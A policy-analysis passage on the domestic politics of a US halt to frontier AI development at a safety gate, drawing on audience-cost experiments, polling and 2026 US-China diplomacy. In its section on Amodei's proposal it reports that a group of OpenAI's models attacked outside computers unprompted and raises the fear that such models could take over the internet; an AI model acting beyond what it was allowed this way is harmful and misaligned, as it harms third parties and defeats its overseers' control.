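When a safety gate is triggered, though, the president has a reason to change course. Levendusky and Horowitz tested the effect of such a reason in 2012 by telling some respondents that the president had backed down after receiving new information. Approval was 39%, compared with 33% for a president who never got involved, a difference that could be due to chance.

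In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 2,226 Americans, recruited online in the summer of 2014 and divided into six groups. They added a scenario in which a president promises to stay out of the conflict and then joins it.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
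| Threatened force, then backed down | 29% |
| Threatened force, then backed down, citing new information | 65% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% |

Approval of a president who backed down without an explanation was 22 points lower than approval of one who stayed out. When the president explained that new information suggested fighting was not in America's interest, and military experts agreed, approval was 14 points higher than for staying out. In a follow-up survey, intelligence alone and expert agreement alone each reduced the loss of approval from changing course, with intelligence reducing it slightly more.

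This is the closest match to a safety gate, where the president would have both test results and a vote by an expert board. But the survey presented the new information as settled fact. A real president would face opponents with their own experts, and might be unable to publish test results from a classified project. The survey also did not describe what happened afterward, so it cannot measure the blame for falling behind. The sample was young, with 86% of respondents under 44.

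In the last two rows of the table, a president who promised to stay out and then used force lost 12 points, but almost none when he cited new information. A president who promises to halt and later resumes is in a similar position, and could therefore end a halt early with little political damage by announcing that the danger had passed. This gives China less reason to trust a televised promise. Levy and his co-authors suspect that respondents understood the promise to stay out as applying only for the time being. If so, a halt with a published condition for resuming would be harder to abandon quietly.

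### Doubts about audience costs in real crises

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders rarely make threats they cannot get out of, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is right than whether it is consistent. Supporters of the theory reply that leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making the commitment, so heavy penalties seldom appear in the record. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with history.

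Other experiments support the view that a policy's substance matters more than a leader's consistency. Chaudoin (2012) asked Americans about a leader who broke a trade agreement. People who already favored or opposed free trade reacted little to the broken commitment, and only those with no opinion cared much. Clark's *Trade Rage* reports that Americans disapproved when a president threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay for the tariffs.

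Partisanship can also protect a president who reverses course. The University of Maryland's *Freedom to Flip-Flop* describes research on why President Trump's reversal over withdrawing troops from Syria did not hurt his approval. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) found in *Is There a Trump Effect?* that both Trump and Obama could reduce the political damage from backing down by saying it served America's interest. Democrats accepted that argument from Trump as well.

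Breaking a promise to win the race is therefore probably not the main danger for a president who can explain the halt. Trager and Vavreck (2011) add in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that the cost of backing down means little unless it is compared with the cost of going ahead, which in their experiments included war. A president at a safety gate would likewise need to compare the anger over a halt with the anger if the project continued and something went wrong.

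### Hawks, doves and the price of support

The charge of weakness depends partly on who orders the halt. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could go to China. In 2017 they had 1,200 American adults read about a fictional president facing a dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027. Participants read about either a hawk or a dove, who then either kept to the existing policy or withdrew troops and canceled military exercises.

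The withdrawal raised disapproval of a dovish president by about 35 points and of a hawkish one by 12, according to the two researchers' article *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020). Respondents then learned how China had reacted. When China took advantage, both presidents lost support, the dove much more. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval but the dove still lost some. A dovish leader who ordered a halt might therefore not benefit politically even if China matched it.

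A hawkish president could most easily win Americans' support for a halt, but might have the most trouble convincing China that it was real. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that a hawk's conciliatory gesture may be received worse in the rival country, which could cancel out the hawk's advantage at home.

Dovish leaders can still get agreements through, but they have to concede more at home than hawks do. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains why with a model of the Senate. Most senators cannot judge whether an arms treaty is safe. They know that a dove would like to cut weapons whatever the rival does, so they learn little from a dove's support for the treaty. A hawkish senator who specializes in defense knows more, and would demand a larger concession to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. The other senators can therefore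 learn something from the endorsement even when they know the president made concessions to get it.

Presidents Nixon and Carter both agreed to more military spending while seeking support for nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union. Nixon gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff money for a new submarine and bomber, though his administration had wanted both anyway, and the Senate approved his 1972 agreements 88–2. Carter needed Senator Sam Nunn's support for the next agreement, SALT II, and Nunn wanted the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation. Carter raised his request from 3 percent to about 4. Senate approval still looked possible until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

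The later pair shows a similar gap. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed with no votes against it. Barack Obama's New START, which had broadly similar terms, passed 71–26 after he had committed about $85 billion over ten years to modernizing the nuclear arsenal. Relations with Russia had worsened between the two votes, so the presidents' reputations explain only part of the difference.

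A dovish president might try to win support for an AI halt as Carter and Obama did for their arms control treaties, by offering extra spending, this time on chips, data centers or military AI. Those offers would fit poorly with a halt, because the new chips could train the next model and China would count them. The spending that Carter and Obama offered did not undo the limits in their treaties, and Moscow did not object to it. Better security for model weights and stronger defenses against cyberattack would suit a halt much better, and hawks could sincerely support both.

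Kreps and her co-authors also find that polarization makes Senate approval harder to win, especially for Democrats, and encourages presidents to bypass the Senate with executive agreements. The next president can drop an executive agreement more easily than a treaty, which would give China another reason to doubt a US commitment to halt.

### What Americans say about slowing down

Public pressure can build against a halt already in force. According to the JFK Library, a Gallup poll in July 1961, during the nuclear test moratorium and soon after Khrushchev's threats over Berlin, found that Americans approved of testing by two to one. Kennedy still did not resume testing before the Soviet Union did, and two years later the Senate approved the limited test ban by 80 votes to 19.

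Public opinion on AI in 2026 appears much more favorable to a halt. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in each. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

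People who say that AI is moving too fast may not accept the risk of China catching up. Gallup's 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, came closer to testing that trade-off. In it, 80% favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% favored developing as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But stopping a project is a more drastic step than adopting rules that slow it.

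Voters can still favor caution when a poll names the rival. In June 2024, Time published the results of a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors a more cautious approach to AI, which gave voters several options for handling the race. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build as fast as possible to outpace China.

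The question's wording favored caution, because voters could choose safety and still restrain China. In another question, three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach to rushing to be first, but the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it sounded tough as well as safe.

The Arctic experiment, by contrast, named China, described a real American concession, and left open whether China would exploit it. Disapproval rose for both kinds of president. Pollsters trying to predict the reaction to a unilateral halt would have to do the same. They might ask whether the United States should stop for six months if China kept going, and then whether respondents would change their answer if inspectors could check that China had stopped too.

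Support may also be shallow. Just before the Senate voted on New START in December 2010, a Pew survey found that a majority of Americans supported it, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Opinion on a subject that most people have barely followed could change quickly once politicians they trust take sides.

### Who would fight a halt, and who would defend it

Investors would have the most immediate reason to object. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40% of the American stock market's value was tied to expectations about AI. If a halt cut the value of those shares by 20% and left all others unchanged, the whole market would fall by 8%. The actual reaction would depend on the halt's scope. Investors might lose little if it stopped only a secret government project and companies could keep selling their existing models. But if the project had absorbed the leading companies' compute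 and staff, a halt would put much of the industry's expected growth in doubt.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has warned that a safety regulator would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and handicap the United States, because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks also accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that its smaller competitors could not afford. The investor Gavin Baker worries that talk of danger has turned the public against data centers and could cause America to lose its lead.

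Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, including the labeling of data and AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while closely regulating nuclear material. These examples rebut the claim that any regulation means losing, but they don't address Sacks's argument about a halt, because a country can require labels on AI-generated images without slowing the training of its next model.

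Defense interests would probably bargain before they tried to block a halt. During the SALT II debate, a Pentagon official wrote that the Joint Chiefs had used the treaty as "a tacit lever" to get stronger American forces. Military leaders might accept an AI halt on similar terms, but their public opposition would be very damaging, because senators with little technical knowledge look to them for guidance. Companies with government contracts for chips and data centers would lobby their own members of Congress, arguing that a halt would threaten jobs.

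Safety advocates have gained allies inside the industry. Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, and industry employees have signed "Pacing the Frontier". These employees could help a president explain a halt, because they would be arguing against their employers' commercial interest. But a state project would probably have hired some of the most persuasive ones and forbidden them to talk.

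The losses from a halt would also fall on organized groups that knew exactly what they were losing, while the benefits would be spread over everyone. A president could therefore face louder opposition than support even if two-thirds of the country backed the halt in a poll.

### Whether China's leaders pay less

Xi Jinping does not face competitive elections or an opposition party, and China's state media would run months of stories about a lost race only if the government wanted them. Chinese AI companies are far less free to campaign against official policy. Xi could order a halt, keep it secret, and end it with little public explanation.

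Leaders who don't face elections can still be removed. Khrushchev's colleagues ousted him in October 1964, two years after he backed down in the Cuban Missile Crisis, though they had many other complaints. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* estimates the domestic political costs of backing down for each country, without assuming that they depend only on whether the state is democratic. It finds that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries all affect them. China has no free press and no easy way to remove its leader, but it has a long rivalry with the United States.

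Xi could also be accused of accepting second place, whereas an American president who halted would be giving up part of a lead. The charge would be harder to answer because Xi has told the Politburo to face up to China's gap and seize the initiative. Officers and officials who had built their careers on catching up might resent a halt, especially if Washington had requested it.

Outsiders could see little of this, so China would have trouble using it to make a promise believable. Beijing can follow American polls and congressional hearings, but Washington has no comparable public sources on the mood of the Politburo. Even so, a rival may miss the American signals. Snyder and Borghard found that Khrushchev behaved during the Cuban missile crisis as if he did not understand the political damage Kennedy would suffer for backing down.

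Suspicion of China would in turn make a halt more politically damaging for an American president. In a 2019 follow-up with 1,455 people, Mattes and Weeks found that Americans were more opposed to reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not trust the other country to keep its side of the bargain. A reciprocal halt with inspections would therefore be easier to defend than one that relied on Chinese goodwill.

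### How a president could lower the cost

An expert finding is the protection with the best evidence, since citing new information more than removed the penalty for backing down in the experiment by Levy and colleagues. A vote by Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board would provide such a finding, and the president could add that the law required the project to stop. The finding would be more convincing if members appointed by each party supported it, while a narrow party-line vote might do more harm than good.

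Support from the other party would help most if it came from people known to be tough on China. A hawkish senator cleared to examine the secret evidence could tell colleagues that the danger was real, much as Carter hoped Nunn would do for SALT II. The president should brief such people well before a gate is triggered. Politicians who helped write the rule would find it harder to call the halt a surrender, and would share the blame if China moved ahead.

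A fixed end date would reassure investors and give senators an answer when voters asked how long the halt would last. But if the repair were not ready by then, extending the halt would look like a broken promise, and critics would already be angrier. The president could avoid some of this damage by instead announcing a review date and publishing at the start what the safety board would need to see before work resumed. An extension would then follow the announced plan, though the president would still have to explain why the repair was taking so long.

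## How the United States and China have answered proposals to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly called for slower development. Both governments responded within days, and their leaders discussed AI in Washington later that month and in Shenzhen in November. Their statements are the best available guide to how each government would treat a halt by the other.

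### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called on companies to make models more capable at a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's models had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

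The plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
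- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own, and that step gives outsiders access without limiting speed. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. A state that stopped at a safety gate would go considerably further than he proposed.

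Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media that a slower pace was needed, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that the four biggest labs had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Endorsing a slower pace commits a company to much less than agreeing to stop when a gate is triggered, and a company can keep endorsing it while waiting for its rivals or the government to act.

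### Beijing's objection to the terms

Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) took the remark from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and observed that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

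The ministry had a point about the terms. Suppose American developers worked at half speed for a year. If China continued at full speed, an eight-month American lead would shrink to two months. If chip controls held China to half speed as well, the capability gap would stay the same, and at that pace China would need 16 months instead of eight to reach the current American level. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but that is true only if China slows down too. The chip controls are meant to slow China whether or not it agrees.

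A reciprocal halt could still be worth something to China under such terms. Suppose chip controls cut the rival's chance of finishing first in the worked example from 20% to 10%, whether or not there is a halt. A halt by both sides is then worth 0.35 to the rival, compared with 0.29 for a race, because the halt makes a catastrophe less likely. This assumes that Chinese leaders think the danger is as great as it is in the example. If they thought the risk was small with or without a halt, they would see almost nothing to gain by stopping and would have good reason to bargain over chips instead.

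The Global Times also quoted Chinese researchers, who do not speak for the government. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Experts in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), also in the Global Times, argued that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. But experts in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the same newspaper, urged cooperation on safety, arguing that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks.

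Xi Jinping's statements were milder than the commerce ministry's. On September 24, at the White House, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI "under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, also lists loss of control as a danger. The framework is voluntary guidance for managing AI within China. It is evidence that Chinese officials have considered the danger a safety gate is meant to address, but a government can aim to keep AI under human control without slowing down.

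### What the September summit produced

Xi's state visit ended on September 25 with two modest agreements on AI, one to hold a regular dialogue between the governments on its risks and benefits and the other to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Both appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of outcomes published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua's list includes nothing about slowing AI development.

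The two accounts use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Xinhua's English list still calls it AI. The difference is harmless here, but the two governments would need to agree on their terms much more precisely to decide which training violated a halt.

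Neither government's announcement defines what would count as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreed limit on training would be hard to reconcile with that restriction.

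On September 26, Trump refused to slow AI development and told reporters he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because the United States was leading by a lot. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). Three days later, he and the leaders of six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

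### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's public statements about AI risk became less dismissive between September and November, but not steadily. On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. A day later he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

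At the talks in Shenzhen that month, Trump went further and said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that understanding, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

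Even a written promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would not commit a state to halting AI development. The promise concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could keep it in full while training more capable models as fast as possible.

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

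Most of these remarks would be consistent with Trump accepting some limits that bind China equally, but rejecting any that would make the United States lose its lead or that an international body would enforce. Only a reciprocal halt could meet those conditions. Or he may simply have been responding to different audiences. In November he did not take back his refusal to slow down.

### Whether a shared slowdown is possible

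American analysts disagreed about how much to expect from the two governments. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz were among the more hopeful. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress two weeks before the summit, they wanted the two countries to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. They thought this might create room to keep AI under human control despite the competition. The summit set up a place to discuss such definitions but did not produce any.

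Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, reported before the summit that experts expected no deal. The article described both leaders as seemingly uninterested in slowing down and perhaps even hostile to it. The summit ended without a deal. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was more cautious about ruling one out, because fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

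Part of the disagreement is about which dangers matter most. In the Brookings podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Thomas Wright, Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan discuss whether fears for human survival are overshadowing more immediate threats. The answer affects what the two countries should try to negotiate. A channel for reporting incidents is a sensible response to AI-assisted hacking, but it does much less about a model that nobody can control, because it may be too late to stop the model by the time there is an incident to report.

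At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed American legislation with a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and he still wanted coordination with China alongside strict export controls.

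Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that Washington was serious, and the government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

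Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. The lead is also a problem for Amodei's plan, because in the running example the five usable months are less than half of the shorter delay he hopes for. If either is right about the time needed, a domestic slowdown would depend on China slowing as well, by agreement or because of chip controls.

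### What a state that halted first could expect

The United States and China now have several ways to tell each other about a halt, though they did not design any of them for that purpose.

| Channel | Status | Use in a halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | Both governments agreed in September to set it up | A quick warning that a gate had been triggered | No published definition of an incident |
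| AI dialogue | Agreed in September, with an exchange due by November | Sharing test results and answering questions | Its stated purpose is to exchange views, not to negotiate limits |
| Leaders' meetings | Four planned for 2026 | A direct request to reciprocate | Infrequent, with little time for technical detail |
| Military crisis communication | Both militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum | Calming fears of an attack during a halt | Says nothing about AI training |

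The incident channel would be the fastest, but a safety gate is meant to stop work before anything goes wrong outside the laboratory. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a failed test inside a secret project was an incident. The dialogue would suit test results better. But if its exchanges are about two months apart, a six-week repair could begin and end between them.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to stop if the other does. They have not agreed on limits to training or internal use, or on inspections to verify such limits. Neither has promised to give notice before resuming, or to refrain from sabotage while the other is stopped. A US president who halted tomorrow could notify Beijing within hours but would have to negotiate everything else during the halt, as the US lead shrank.

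The American response to a Chinese halt is easier to predict than the Chinese response to an American one. Trump argues against cooperation on the grounds that the United States is ahead. A Chinese halt would put it further ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also said that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China. On this evidence, Beijing would expect an American government to carry on after a Chinese halt, much as the Reagan administration did after Gorbachev's.

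How China would respond to an American halt is less clear. Xi's calls for cooperation are weak evidence that he would reciprocate, because China gives up nothing by making them while Trump is refusing. They also serve China's interests, since it is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down. But the plan that China's commerce ministry objected to combined a slowdown with chip controls, and Beijing has not publicly rejected a slowdown on equal terms.

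Lifland's plan would test this by forcing China to respond to an actual halt. A six-week halt would use up less than a fifth of the eight-month lead. A president could improve the odds of China agreeing by making a specific request, for example a matching six-week halt at named sites, and by offering some relief from chip controls. That relief would address Beijing's stated objection, but it would also weaken one of the protections that make a halt tolerable for the United States.

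The two governments could close one of these gaps before any gate is triggered. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in the United States before the end of the year, and they could agree that a triggered safety gate counts as an incident. This would not require either country to slow down, but the first message about a halt would arrive through a channel both sides expected to use for it.
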